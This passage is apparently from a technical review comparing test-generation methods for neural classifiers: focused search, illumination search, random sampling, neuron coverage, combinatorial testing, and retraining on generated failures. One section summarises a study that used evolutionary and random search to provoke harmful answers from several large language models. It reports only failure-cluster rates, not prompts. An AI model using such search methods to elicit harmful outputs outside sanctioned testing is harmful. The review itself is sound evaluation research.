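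The later driving experiment measured search effort differently. According to Zohdinasab, ten DeepHyperion-CS runs per feature pair covered all the targets on that pair's map, whereas DeepAtash-LR ran ten times for each target. DeepHyperion-CS's average of 0.06 failures on target comes from only five failures across the eight targets, so the sixtyfold advantage that Zohdinasab reports for DeepAtash-LR is very imprecise. The two tools performed about equally well on most of the grey targets by the statistical test.

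That experiment also shows that focusing can fail when each test is slow. On the three targets where DeepAtash without a surrogate found nothing, DeepHyperion-CS, also without a surrogate, averaged 1.5, 0.4 and 1.0 failures close to the target. Focusing alone therefore can't explain DeepAtash-LR's lead over DeepHyperion-CS.

The experiments support using a focused search on small classifiers when a tester needs many failures from one cell that a broad search rarely reaches. DeepAtash found more on-target failures than the broad search in 17 of 18 cases across images and text. The size of the advantage depends on how the tester chooses the cells and how many there are.

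### A fairer test

Researchers could make the comparison fairer by choosing the target cells before running either tool. They could group cells by number of training inputs, such as none, one to ten, and more than ten, and draw ten cells at random from each group. In the group with no training inputs, they could draw only from cells that contain at least one input from the field, which would show that the combination of features is possible. They should tune both tools for the same amount of time on a separate set of cells.

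The total running time should also be the same for 1, 5 and 25 targets on the same map. DeepAtash would divide that time among the targets, and DeepHyperion would use all of it to search the whole map. The test could also include a version of DeepHyperion that keeps only inputs from a 5 × 5 block of cells around the target. If this version did as well as DeepAtash, the gain would come from searching a smaller area, not from DeepAtash's fitness functions. The test should also include a random search, which the published comparison lacked and which Arcuri and Briand consider the minimum baseline.

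For every tool, researchers should save each distinct failure in the target cell, with no archive limit, and have people check a sample of the labels. To compare variety fairly, they could draw the same number of failures from each tool, say ten, and calculate the average distance between failures from the same tool. If a tool finds fewer than ten, they should report that instead of a diversity score.

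The analysis should treat each target as one observation, because repeated runs on one cell provide no information about other cells. The researchers would calculate *Â* for each target and then count the targets on which the focused search does better. Ten one-hour runs on each of 30 targets would take 300 hours per tool, less than the 540 hours that the six DeepAtash configurations needed for digits alone. Plotting the failures per target against the number of targets would then show a tester how many targets it takes for a broad search to become the better use of the time.

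## Comparison with random and coverage-guided testing

DeepAtash outperformed DeepHyperion by a factor of roughly twelve, but DeepHyperion is also a guided search. Zohdinasab and colleagues ran no random baseline for DeepAtash. They write that a comparison is impossible because random techniques produce few or no inputs on target. Even a count of zero would be informative, though, and without a random baseline it is hard to tell how much of DeepAtash's yield depends on its search.

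### When random sampling is enough

Suppose a program draws *N* random inputs, a share *p* of them land in the target cell, and the classifier gets a share *q* of those wrong. Then:

expected failures = *N* × *p* × *q*

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *pq*)^*N* ≈ 1 − e^(−*Npq*)

In an invented case, the program draws 36,000 digits in an hour, one in 10,000 lands in the cell, and 20% of those fail. On average, the program produces 3.6 digits in the cell and 0.72 failures, and about half of these one-hour runs find no failure. A 95% chance of at least one failure requires about 150,000 digits, or just over four hours. DeepAtash averaged about 16 on-target failures per hour, so Zohdinasab and colleagues would be right about random tools in a case like this.

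If one digit in 100 lands in the cell, random sampling produces 360 digits there in the same hour, and 72 of them fail at a 20% failure rate. At that rate, random sampling matches DeepAtash's 16 failures once about one digit in 450 lands in the cell.

The speed of the generator matters as much as the rarity of the cell. The VAE in Maryam and colleagues' benchmark can produce a thousand digits in under a second. If the classifier and the feature metrics kept up, an hour would give 3.6 million digits. Even if only one in 10,000 landed in the cell, that would yield about 72 failures there. The benchmark's diffusion model would produce fewer than 4,000 digits in that hour, probably none of them in the cell. Random sampling can't fill a cell that the generator never reaches, however fast the generator is.

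For DeepAtash, the fairest random baseline would keep the same seeds, control-point moves and validity rules but choose survivors at random. This baseline would probably reach the target cell more often than sampling from scratch, because some of the 800 fives already lean left and the review seeds were all less than five cells from the target. The digit results of DeepAtash's single-objective GA suggest that selection matters mainly for reaching the cell. Even for that purpose, selection might help only a little, since random redrawing filled almost as many cells as hill climbing in Feldt and Poulding's experiment.

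Random sampling can also estimate how often the generator's inputs in the cell fail, which the biased output of a search can't do.

### Random baselines in recent studies

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare guided search with random or nearly random search over the same inputs. None of the searches targets a chosen feature combination, so the results apply only to finding failures in general.

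The closest to digit testing is by Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*. They searched the latent space of a conditional GAN with an evolutionary algorithm and with a simpler local search, giving both the same number of evaluations. The local search mutates one latent vector at a time and starts again from a new one after 1,000 evaluations without improvement. The numbers of misclassified images were:

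| Images | Evolution | Local search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 1 | 31,555 | 29,029 | 1.09 |
| Digit 3 | 108,399 | 88,217 | 1.23 |
| Digit 6 | 9,622 | 3,711 | 2.59 |
| Digit 9 | 1,698 | 720 | 2.36 |
| All ten digits | 523,273 | 410,017 | 1.28 |
| All CIFAR-10 classes | 2,990,348 | 2,193,465 | 1.36 |

Evolution's advantage was largest for 6 and 9, the two digits with the fewest failures. That fits the calculation above, in which guidance helps when failures are rare. But the local search also uses the fitness function, so purely random sampling might have done worse. The counts include every failing image that either method produced, and many may be near-duplicates.

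*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) compares evolutionary search with a truly random baseline. It tests applications built on large language models rather than classifiers, including an in-car assistant that recommends restaurants. Each test has named features, including topic, politeness, slang and spelling errors. A language model writes a request with those features, and another judges the application's reply. The search and the baseline use the same generator and differ only in how they choose the features.

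Evolution found about 2.5 times as many failures as the baselines on average, and up to 4.3 times as many. In the safety tests, which tried to provoke harmful answers from six models, random search nevertheless reached more kinds of failure on four of them:

| Model under test | Failure clusters reached by evolution | Failure clusters reached by random search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-16B | 79% | 89% |
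| Mistral 7B | 82% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 89% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 86% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 93% |
| GPT-5-chat | 98% | 96% |

Random search found more clusters of failures on the models that were easier to break, even though counting clusters usually favours the tool that finds more failures. An evolutionary search tends to stay in a region where it finds many failures, while random search continues to sample other regions.

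In a follow-up, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) added two techniques that DeepAtash also uses: rewarding distance from the inputs in an archive and regularly replacing weak candidates with new ones. They ran more than a million tests across 18 combinations of application and model. In nearly all of these combinations, every guided version found substantially more failures than random search. The versions that rewarded diversity found fewer failures than plain evolution but covered a wider range of failure types. The researchers compared variety using the same number of failures from each method, so that finding more failures gave no advantage.

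Both studies use a language model to identify failures. In the first, the judge for the safety tests had an F1 score of 0.79. Guided search may be better than random search at finding requests that the judge wrongly labels as failures, which would exaggerate its advantage.

The advantage of guided search over random search depends partly on how many tests each method can run. *Where World Models Break* (2026) looks for inputs that make world models fail. These models are networks that predict how an environment will change. Each method could test 64 of 12,016 candidates. Random search found at least one candidate above the failure threshold in 10.9% of runs, a standard guided method in 40.6%, and the paper's own method in 54.7%. The random search result implies that only about 20 candidates were above the threshold. With 2,000 tests instead of 64, random search would almost certainly find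 one too.

*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Evolutionary Algorithms* (2025) searched the latent spaces of image generators for pictures that score well on quality measures. Evolution beat random search on most of these measures, but showed no improvement over it on one generator, PixArt-α. A tester who changes the generator should therefore repeat the random baseline.

### How neuron-coverage tools work

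Coverage-guided testing comes from ordinary software, where testers check how much of the code their tests execute. A neural network has no comparable branches in its code, so researchers count neurons instead. A neuron is covered if at least one test input pushes its output above a threshold:

neuron coverage = covered neurons / all neurons

A test set that activates 2,680 of a network's 3,350 neurons has 80% neuron coverage. Testers hope that inactive neurons correspond to untested behaviour.

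DeepXplore, which Pei and colleagues introduced in 2017, was the first tool to generate tests this way. It needs at least two networks trained for the same task and an image that all of them put in the same class *c*. It then repeatedly changes the pixels in whatever direction increases this sum fastest:

objective = other networks' confidence in *c* − *λ*₁ × one network's confidence in *c* + *λ*₂ × output of an inactive neuron

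The first two terms make one network disagree with the rest, and the third raises coverage. *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set the balance between them.

DLFuzz, from 2018, needs only one network:

objective = confidence in the runner-up classes − confidence in the original class + *λ* × outputs of the selected neurons

It keeps the change to the image small and continues from altered images that raise coverage.

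DLFuzz and DeepHyperion both push an image towards misclassification, and DLFuzz's objective, apart from its neuron term, is much like DeepHyperion's margin with the sign reversed. The neuron term adds a reward for activating neurons, whereas DeepHyperion sorts its inputs by readable features. A large number of failures from DLFuzz is therefore weak evidence that neuron coverage helps find them, because the misclassification terms could produce them alone. Running DLFuzz with *λ* set to 0 would remove the neuron term and separate the two effects.

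A tester also cannot use neuron coverage to target a thin digit that leans left, because a search could activate every neuron in the network without producing one.

### DeepHyperion-CS against DLFuzz and DeepJanus

In their digit experiments, Zohdinasab and colleagues compared DeepHyperion-CS with DLFuzz and DeepJanus. Like DeepHyperion-CS, DeepJanus moves control points, but it searches for the frontier of the classifier's behaviour. It returns pairs of similar digits, one that the classifier gets right and one that it gets wrong, and rewards pairs that differ from those already found.

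Each tool ran 30 times for an hour. The researchers placed the results on feature maps with up to 25 cells per axis and counted the cells that contained a failure. DeepHyperion-CS and the original DeepHyperion overtook the other two tools within three minutes and had significantly more failing cells on every pair of features. With orientation and moves as axes, DeepHyperion-CS filled about three times as many cells as DeepJanus.

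DeepJanus returns only some of the inputs it generates, so to make the comparison fair, the researchers scored both its final output and every input from the run. Scoring every input gave a higher count, but it was still well below DeepHyperion-CS's.

Counting cells still favours DeepHyperion-CS, because it keeps one input per cell and spends its whole hour looking for new cells, while the other two tools have no information about the map. By this measure, a tool that found 200 failures in 200 cells would beat one that found 5,000 failures in 60 cells, despite finding far fewer failures.

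DLFuzz is even more limited. Its pixel changes are too faint to alter slant or thickness much, so most of its images stay in the same cell as their seed. The fives in the MNIST test set fill only 88 cells of a 25 × 25 map of orientation and moves, so if DLFuzz starts from them, it can't reach many more than 88 cells, however many failures it produces. DeepHyperion-CS found failures in more than 200 cells.

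The result therefore shows that small pixel changes don't explore a feature map. This is useful to a tester who wants unusual digits, but it doesn't show that DLFuzz is worse at finding failures. The comparison with DeepJanus is more informative because DeepJanus and DeepHyperion-CS change digits in the same way. On simulated roads, DeepJanus did nearly as well as DeepHyperion-CS, and matched it on two of the three feature pairs when the researchers counted all of DeepJanus's inputs.

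### DeepFeature's opposite result

*Feature Map Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DeepFeature and compared it with DeepHyperion and two coverage-guided tools, ADAPT and DeepMutation++, by counting failures instead of cells. Each tool had five minutes to make a network misclassify images. DeepHyperion found far fewer failures than DeepFeature. On one MNIST network, the totals were 41,196 for DeepFeature, 3,071 for DeepMutation++, 2,315 for DeepHyperion and 771 for ADAPT.

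According to the paper's text, DeepFeature found 5 to 20 times as many failures as DeepHyperion, but the paper's counts for eight combinations of dataset and network give ratios from 2.8 to 19. DeepHyperion found more failures than ADAPT in seven of the eight combinations and fewer than DeepMutation++ in all eight.

DeepFeature and DeepHyperion use the term "feature map" differently, which has caused a mix-up. In DeepFeature, it means a group of neurons inside the network that responds to one visual pattern, such as an edge. In DeepHyperion, it means the grid of readable features. Huang and colleagues write that DeepHyperion runs an illumination search for each feature map in the model, which makes it slow. But the search that Zohdinasab and colleagues describe uses only the network's output, not its internal groups of neurons. The published version of DeepHyperion also has input models only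 for digits and simulated roads, so it is unclear what Huang and colleagues ran on clothes, house numbers and photographs.

DeepFeature also produces a different kind of failure. It picks the internal groups that react most strongly to small disturbances. For each one, it changes the image so that the group's output moves as far as possible from its original value:

new image = old image + *α* × sign(gradient)

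The gradient gives the direction to change each pixel, and *α* is the size of the step. With the listed settings, each step changes a pixel by one brightness level out of 255, and the total change can't exceed four levels. Luminosity counts the pixels brighter than 127, so only pixels within four levels of that threshold can affect it. The digit therefore almost always stays in its original cell instead of filling an empty one.

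DeepFeature can also count each seed several times, because it attacks the internal groups one after another. With five groups, one image can yield five failures that look the same to a person. DeepHyperion has to redraw a digit for every attempt and can't use gradients to choose the change.

The networks were also weaker, misclassifying 8% to 11% of the MNIST test digits, compared with 0.2% in the DeepHyperion-CS experiments. DeepFeature is clearly faster at collecting images that expose a lack of robustness, but that is little evidence of how well it finds failures among thin, left-leaning digits.

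### Whether neuron coverage tracks failures

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the assumption behind coverage-guided tools that higher neuron coverage makes a better test set. They generated test sets with existing attack algorithms, adding a term that favors inputs that activate more neurons. Test sets with higher coverage exposed fewer failures, contained images that looked less natural, and produced predictions spread less evenly over the classes.

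A network can misclassify a digit while activating only neurons that earlier tests activated, so the failure adds nothing to coverage. It can also activate a new neuron while classifying an image correctly. Changing an image to activate neurons that ordinary images leave inactive may also make it less like an ordinary image, which would explain the loss of naturalness.

Defenders of the approach have responded mainly by proposing finer criteria. One, k-multisection coverage, divides the range of each neuron's output into *k* sections and counts how many the tests reach. Each input gives a neuron only one value, so a test set needs at least *k* inputs to reach every section. With *k* = 1,000, a handful of images can no longer score 100%. Another criterion, neuron path coverage, follows the sequence of neurons that contribute most to a decision.

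Huang and colleagues tested these criteria on a task that is closer to the search for rare features. They altered ordinary test images by rotating, shearing, scaling or blurring them, or by changing their position, brightness or contrast. Some of the resulting digits would lean more than usual. Each method then selected 5% of the images, without seeing the labels, and the researchers counted how many of those the network misclassified. They also scored how quickly each method found different types of error, such as a "9" read as a "7", as it selected more images. The averages over the eight combinations of dataset and network work out as follows:

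| Selection method | Share misclassified | Variety score (maximum 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 25% | 74 |
| Neuron coverage | 25% | 57 |
| k-multisection coverage | 27% | 67 |
| Neuron path coverage | 26% | 59 |
| DeepGini | 56% | 80 |
| DeepFeature | 70% | 83 |

Neuron coverage found no more failures than random selection, and the finer criteria found hardly any more. All three coverage criteria also found a narrower range of errors on average. DeepGini, which doesn't use coverage, picks the images for which the classifier spreads its confidence most evenly over the classes. It found more than twice as many failures as any coverage criterion.

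This experiment selected existing images rather than generating new ones, so it doesn't prove that coverage is useless for guiding a generator. The researchers who ran it also had a competing method, DeepFeature. But the gap between DeepGini and the coverage criteria doesn't depend on DeepFeature, and it supports using the margin, another confidence-based measure, to guide a search.

Recent work has moved away from neuron coverage. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, which introduced LATTE in 2026, compares it only with tools that search a latent space. The paper avoids coverage-guided tools partly because they need access to the network's internals, which a tester may not have. Testers can still use neuron coverage to check whether a test set leaves part of a network inactive, but a high score is not evidence of few failures.

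### Covering combinations of features systematically

Covering combinations of input features is a more serious competitor to evolutionary search, because it can reach rare combinations without a fitness function. Ten features with five values each form 9,765,625 full combinations but only 1,125 pairs of values. Each input contains 45 of those pairs, one for each pair of features, so covering them all takes at least 25 inputs, and in practice a few dozen.

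A systematic plan has less advantage over random sampling when the tester can set every feature directly. With five values per feature, a random input has a 1 in 25 chance of containing a given pair of values and a 1 in 625 chance of containing a given combination of four. After 1,000 random inputs, the pair has almost certainly appeared, and the combination of four has appeared with 80% probability. Random sampling therefore comes close to a systematic plan, which guarantees that both appear.

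The results in *STELLAR* fit this calculation. Sorokin and colleagues found that a method covering combinations of four features performed about as well as random search. ASTRAL, an older tool that works through a table of feature combinations, beat both on only two of the six models, though its smaller set of features may have held it back.

For images, the obstacle is that testers usually can't set features directly. CIT4DNN, which Dola and colleagues published in 2024, gets around this by covering combinations in the latent space of a generative network. It divides each latent dimension into intervals and chooses vectors so that every small combination of intervals appears. To obtain rare inputs, it also limits where in the latent space the vectors may lie. In a VAE, the density of a latent vector *z* is roughly proportional to:

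e^(−‖*z*‖²/2)

Vectors far from the centre are therefore less probable, and they tend to decode into less typical images.

The LATTE paper compares CIT4DNN with SINVAD, which searches a latent space step by step, and with LATTE itself. Each tool generated 10,000 images, and an image counted as a failure if two networks gave it different labels:

| Images | SINVAD | CIT4DNN | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|
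| MNIST | 264 | 718 | 2,756 |
| Clothes (FashionMNIST) | 676 | 2,696 | 4,726 |
| SVHN house numbers | 738 | 2,463 | 4,991 |

CIT4DNN found about three to four times as many disagreements as SINVAD, although it doesn't use the networks' outputs to guide test generation. Covering a latent space evenly can therefore find more disagreements than searching through it step by step. LATTE's higher counts are harder to interpret, because two good networks may reasonably disagree about an image that LATTE has moved towards another class. Counting disagreements also misses every image that both networks get wrong in the same way.

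Rarity in CIT4DNN's latent space differs from the rarity of a target cell. An interval of a latent dimension usually doesn't correspond to a named feature, and a vector far from the centre may decode into a digit with an odd loop instead of a strong slant. To fill a chosen cell, the tester would have to measure every generated image and keep those that fall in it.

In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023), Metzen and colleagues make the features readable by describing each subgroup in a text prompt. A prompt might ask for a small green car in snow, seen from behind. A text-to-image model generates pictures from the prompt, and they measure how often the classifier misclassifies them. They use combinatorial testing because there are too many possible descriptions to test them all. After checking in a controlled setting that the method could identify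 known errors, they used it to find new ones in ImageNet classifiers.

Covering every pair of attribute values can take far less time than trying every combination. Six attributes with five values each give 15,625 possible prompts. With 16 pictures per prompt at 1.9 seconds each, the speed of the diffusion model in Maryam and colleagues' benchmark, trying them all would take five and a half days. Covering every pair requires at least 25 prompts, which would take about 13 minutes. However, each prompt contains 15 pairs, so when one produces many failures, the tester needs further prompts to find out which pair is responsible.

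The method also depends on the generator following the prompt. If the generator draws a blue car when the prompt specifies a green one, the tester may attribute a classifier failure to the wrong subgroup.

Where prompts work, they weaken the case for a focused search. A tester who already has a target can generate random pictures from a single prompt. Suppose half of the pictures land in the target cell and the classifier gets 20% of those wrong. One picture in ten is then a failure in the target cell, and at 1.9 seconds per picture, finding 16 failures takes about five minutes. The search is most valuable when prompts can't control the generator, as with traced digits, or when failures in the cell are so rare that even random sampling from a good prompt misses them.

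### Which method answers which question

| Question | Method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| How often do generated inputs in this cell fail? | Random sampling, keeping the inputs that land in the cell | Impractical if the generator rarely reaches the cell, and the rate may differ in real use |
| Which regions of the feature map contain failures? | Illumination search, such as DeepHyperion-CS | Keeps few inputs for any one cell |
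| Can the classifier fail in a cell that random sampling rarely reaches? | Focused search, such as DeepAtash | Needs a separate run for each cell, and has no published random baseline |
| Can it fail on a rare subgroup that words can describe? | Random pictures from a text prompt | The generator may not follow the prompt |
| Does any pair of features cause trouble? | Combinatorial testing, with prompts or with features the tester can set | May miss errors that need three or more features |
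| Are there failures among less typical images, whatever their features? | CIT4DNN | Latent intervals have no readable names |
| Where does the classifier's answer change between two similar inputs? | DeepJanus | Doesn't aim at chosen features |
| Do faint pixel changes alter the answer? | DLFuzz or DeepFeature | Images stay close to the cells of their seeds |
| Which unlabelled images should people label first? | DeepGini or another measure of confidence | Misses errors the classifier makes confidently |
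| Does the test set leave parts of the network inactive? | Neuron coverage | A high score is no evidence of few failures |

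## Fine-tuning on the generated inputs and checking the gain

After checking the failures, the tester can train the classifier on some of them and see whether it improves. When Zohdinasab and colleagues did this with DeepAtash's output, the networks then classified nearly all of the remaining failures correctly and did slightly better on the original test sets. The experiment's design makes both gains hard to interpret.

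### The procedure and the results

For each pair of features, the researchers collected the failures that DeepAtash had found in and next to the target cells and split them in half. They added one half to the original training set and trained the existing network further on the combined data, for six epochs (passes through the data) with the digit network and five with the review network. Including the original data makes the network less likely to lose what it learned in its original training.

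The researchers then tested the network on the other half of the failures and on the original test set. They repeated the fine-tuning ten times for every DeepAtash run. The average accuracies were:

| Features | Generated failures, before | Generated failures, after | Original test set, before | Original test set, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves and luminosity | 0% | 99.92% | 99.11% | 99.23% |
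| Moves and orientation | 0% | 99.65% | 99.11% | 99.24% |
| Orientation and luminosity | 0% | 99.02% | 99.11% | 99.23% |
| Negative and positive words | 0% | 98.36% | 88.19% | 89.58% |
| Negative words and verbs | 0% | 99.47% | 88.19% | 89.56% |
| Positive words and verbs | 0% | 97.35% | 88.19% | 89.56% |

All the gains were statistically significant. The digit network correctly classified 12 or 13 more of the 10,000 MNIST test images, and the review network about 345 more of the 25,000 test reviews.

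### Why the rise from 0% is less than it looks

The networks started at 0% accuracy on the generated inputs because DeepAtash returns only inputs they misclassify. A second network, trained on the same original data from a different random start, would probably classify some of these inputs correctly because its class boundaries would differ slightly. If it scored 40%, at most 60 percentage points of the gain could be due to training on the generated inputs. Zohdinasab and colleagues didn't measure this baseline.

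The two halves are also very similar because they come from the same seeds and searches. DeepAtash keeps each digit within a distance of 2 from its seed, so two digits from one seed can be at most 4 apart. Shifting a tall stroke sideways by one pixel produces a larger distance than that. If three failures share a seed, a random split puts at least one in each half about three times in four. The network may therefore have trained on near-duplicates of the inputs it was later tested on.

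All the generated digits were fives and all the generated reviews were favourable. A network that labelled every review favourable would therefore score 100% on the generated reviews. Testing on the original test set would reveal such a large bias, but it might not reveal a smaller one confined to the target cell. To check for that, a tester could generate thin, left-leaning sixes and see whether the fine-tuned network now classifies them as fives.

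Wrong labels would also go unnoticed. If some of the "fives" look like sixes, both halves contain the same mistake, so a network that learns it scores higher.

Testing on held-out generated inputs is still common. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) describes a method for choosing which adversarial inputs to retrain on and measures the benefit on a random 10% of each generated set. Such a test can show that the network learned something from the examples, but not how it will handle real inputs with the same features.

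### Why accuracy rose on the original test set

The second gain surprised Zohdinasab and colleagues. They suggest that it might come from better generalisation after training on under-represented feature combinations, and they state this more firmly in their conclusion. At least two other explanations are possible.

One problem is test-set contamination, in which information from the test set leaks into training. DeepAtash's seeds were images of the digit five and favourable reviews from the original test sets, so the researchers fine-tuned each network on correctly labelled close variants of test items and then scored it on those same test sets. The contamination follows from the design, but no experiment has shown how much it affected the scores.

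A rough estimate suggests that contamination doesn't explain the whole gain. The digit network had misclassified 89 test images. If those errors were spread evenly across the test set, only about seven were among the 800 seeds, and correcting all seven would account for little more than half of the gain.

For negative and positive words, DeepAtash's best configuration averaged 90 failures per set of three runs, one for each target. If each fine-tuning used one such set, about 45 reviews went into training. These came from at most 45 seeds, yet the fine-tuned network classified about 350 more test reviews correctly. If each fine-tuning instead pooled all ten runs, the reviews could have come from as many as about 450 seeds, and contamination could explain much more of the gain.

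Contamination can also raise accuracy on test items that have no close variant in the training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on exact or reworded copies of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half left out of training. It stayed flat on a related benchmark, but that comparison is weak because the model scored close to chance there.

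In another of their experiments, only 4 training items in 10,000 were reworded copies, and accuracy on unseen MuSR items still rose by 10 to 11 points. By the estimate above, DeepAtash's additions for moves and luminosity were about 11 in 10,000. A small digit classifier may respond quite differently from a language model. Still, the result suggests that removing the seeds from the test set may not be enough, so a test set from another source is safer.

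The extra training itself could also explain the gains. The digit network originally trained for 12 epochs, and fine-tuning added six more. Zohdinasab and colleagues report no control network that trained for the same extra epochs without the generated inputs. In each task, the gains were almost identical for all three feature pairs, although the generated inputs differed. Extra training would produce that pattern, since it was the same every time. Zohdinasab's 2024 thesis repeats the procedure and the results.

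### Better steering but more failed drives

Zohdinasab and colleagues also fine-tuned the network that steers a simulated car, using roads from DeepAtash-LR, the version with a surrogate. This time they trained on 80% of the failing roads and tested on the other 20%, after 20 more epochs. They also tested the network on ten ordinary roads. Before fine-tuning, the car had completed all of the ordinary roads and none of the targeted ones. Afterwards, the success rates were:

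| Features | Targeted roads | Ordinary roads |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpest bend and position in the lane | 75% | 99% |
| Sharpest bend and number of turns | 57% | 93% |
| Number of turns and variation in steering | 58% | 100% |

The average on targeted roads was 63%, well below the scores for digits and reviews. A single error can make a whole drive fail, whereas a classifier only has to get one answer right.

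The seeds here were randomly generated roads, not test items, so the test set did not have this kind of contamination. The average steering error on ordinary roads still fell by 21% to 24%. A network can therefore improve on ordinary inputs without contamination, but this experiment also lacked a control for the extra epochs.

The success rate on ordinary roads fell for two of the three feature pairs even though the average steering error improved. This can happen because a few large errors can send the car out of its lane even when the average error is lower. The researchers call the drop minimal and found no statistically significant difference from the original 100% success rate, but ten roads are too few to rule out a real decline.

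Whether a drop to 93% is acceptable depends on how common the targeted roads are. Let *s* be their share of all roads in use. For the middle row of the table, the success rates are:

before = 1 − *s*

after = 0.57*s* + 0.93(1 − *s*)

The fine-tuned network does better only if *s* is above about 11%. Even this threshold is optimistic, because it assumes that the original network fails on every road with those features, whereas DeepAtash-LR returned only the roads where that network failed.

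### Studies that test on real images

In *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024) separated the effects of extra training, extra images and search. They tested two networks that label every pixel of an image, one for street scenes and one for the surface of Mars. Their tool, DESIGNATE, searches a simulator for scenes that the network labels badly and uses a GAN to make them look realistic.

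They added up to 900 generated images to the training set, retrained for 100 epochs and tested the network on real photographs. They measured the overlap between the predicted and true areas:

overlap = correct pixels / (correct pixels + false pixels + missed pixels)

For street scenes they counted only cars, and for Mars they averaged over the types of terrain. The median overlaps were:

| Training | Street scenes | Mars |
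|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 100 more epochs, no new images | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Randomly generated images | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Images from the search | 0.90 | 0.53 |

For street scenes, extra training alone accounts for 0.02 of the total gain of 0.08. Random images add 0.01, and choosing images by search adds 0.05. For Mars, the same steps add 0.03, 0.02 and 0.04. Without the two middle rows, a reader might credit the search with the whole gain.

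The median also doesn't show that the network's best results on Mars got worse. Before retraining, a quarter of the test images had an overlap of at least 0.77. After retraining on images from the search, that threshold fell to 0.69. The realism of the training images also mattered. When Attaoui and colleagues retrained the Mars network on raw simulator images, its average overlap fell from 0.49 to 0.47.

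*Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) reports a test closer to digit classification. Its tool, ARGUS, blends the latent code of one image with that of an image from another class. The researchers made 1,000 images from training seeds, added them to the training set and fine-tuned for ten epochs. As a control, they moved 1,000 real images from the test set into the training set instead. The accuracies were:

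| Images | Before | With 1,000 real images | With 1,000 ARGUS images (best setting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.12% | 98.21% | 99.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.24% | 85.72% | 88.02% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 75.52% | 75.79% | 76.47% |

Using training seeds avoids the main problem with DeepAtash's experiment, and the control adds the same number of images. The generated images helped more than the real ones on all three datasets. However, moving images out of the test set changes the test, and comparing the best of three ARGUS settings with a single control favors ARGUS. The control's gain on MNIST was 0.09 percentage points, not far below DeepAtash's 0.12 to 0.13, though the networks were different.

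*DILLEMA* (2025) reports a much larger gain, a 20.19% improvement on the original ImageNet test images after 90 epochs of training on both original and generated images. Training a network for the same 90 epochs on the original images alone would show how much of that gain came from the generated ones.

When a simulator can't supply the correct labels, people have to label the generated images before retraining. *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025), a follow-up to DESIGNATE, argues that this can cost less than collecting and labelling field images, because the search selects images likely to cause failures.

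None of these experiments targeted a chosen feature combination and then tested the network on real inputs with that combination. A tester who wants to know whether focused generation fixes a weakness in practice has to run that test.

### A protocol for checking a repair

1. **Set aside real inputs first.** Collect labelled inputs from the field, both from the target cell and from ordinary use. Don't use them as seeds or to choose settings. About 200 from the cell give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 20% to 10%.
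2. **Take seeds from the training data.** The original test set then stays separate from the generated inputs.
3. **Split the generated inputs by seed.** Put all the descendants of one seed on the same side. If the generator blends two images, neither image should contribute to both sides.
4. **Check the labels on both sides.** Remove inputs that people no longer assign to the seed's class.
5. **Train the controls.** Start every network from the same original and give them all the same number of training steps. Add the same number of inputs wherever the comparison involves new data.
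6. **Repeat the training.** Ten repeats with different random seeds show how much the result varies by chance.

The controls isolate different parts of the gain:

| Added to the original training data | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The effect of extra training |
| Ordinary labelled inputs | The effect of more data |
| Generated inputs from across the feature map | The effect of generated data in general |
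| Generated inputs from the target cell | The effect of aiming at the cell |

If there are no field inputs, researchers can create an artificial shift. They could remove all thin, left-leaning digits from the training set, train a network on the rest, and run DeepAtash on that cell from the remaining seeds. They could then test the repaired network on the removed digits, which are real data. This works only for cells that contain real digits, but it needs no new data.

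To compare two networks on the same inputs, count the inputs that only the new network gets right (*c*) and those that only the old one gets right (*b*). McNemar's test uses:

*z* = (*c* − *b*) / √(*b* + *c*)

A *z* above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. If fine-tuning corrects 40 test digits and breaks 27, the net gain is 13 and *z* is 13/√67, or about 1.6, which is not significant. If it corrects 13 and breaks none, *z* is 3.6. DeepAtash's digit results fit either case, because the published accuracies give only the net change. The paper's significance tests compare repeated training runs, so they show that the gain recurs on that test set but not that it would appear on new digits.

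The tester should also examine the 27 broken inputs separately. If most are sixes that the network now classifies as fives, the repair has moved the error to another class. The tester can then add sixes with the same slant and thickness to the training data and run the comparison again.
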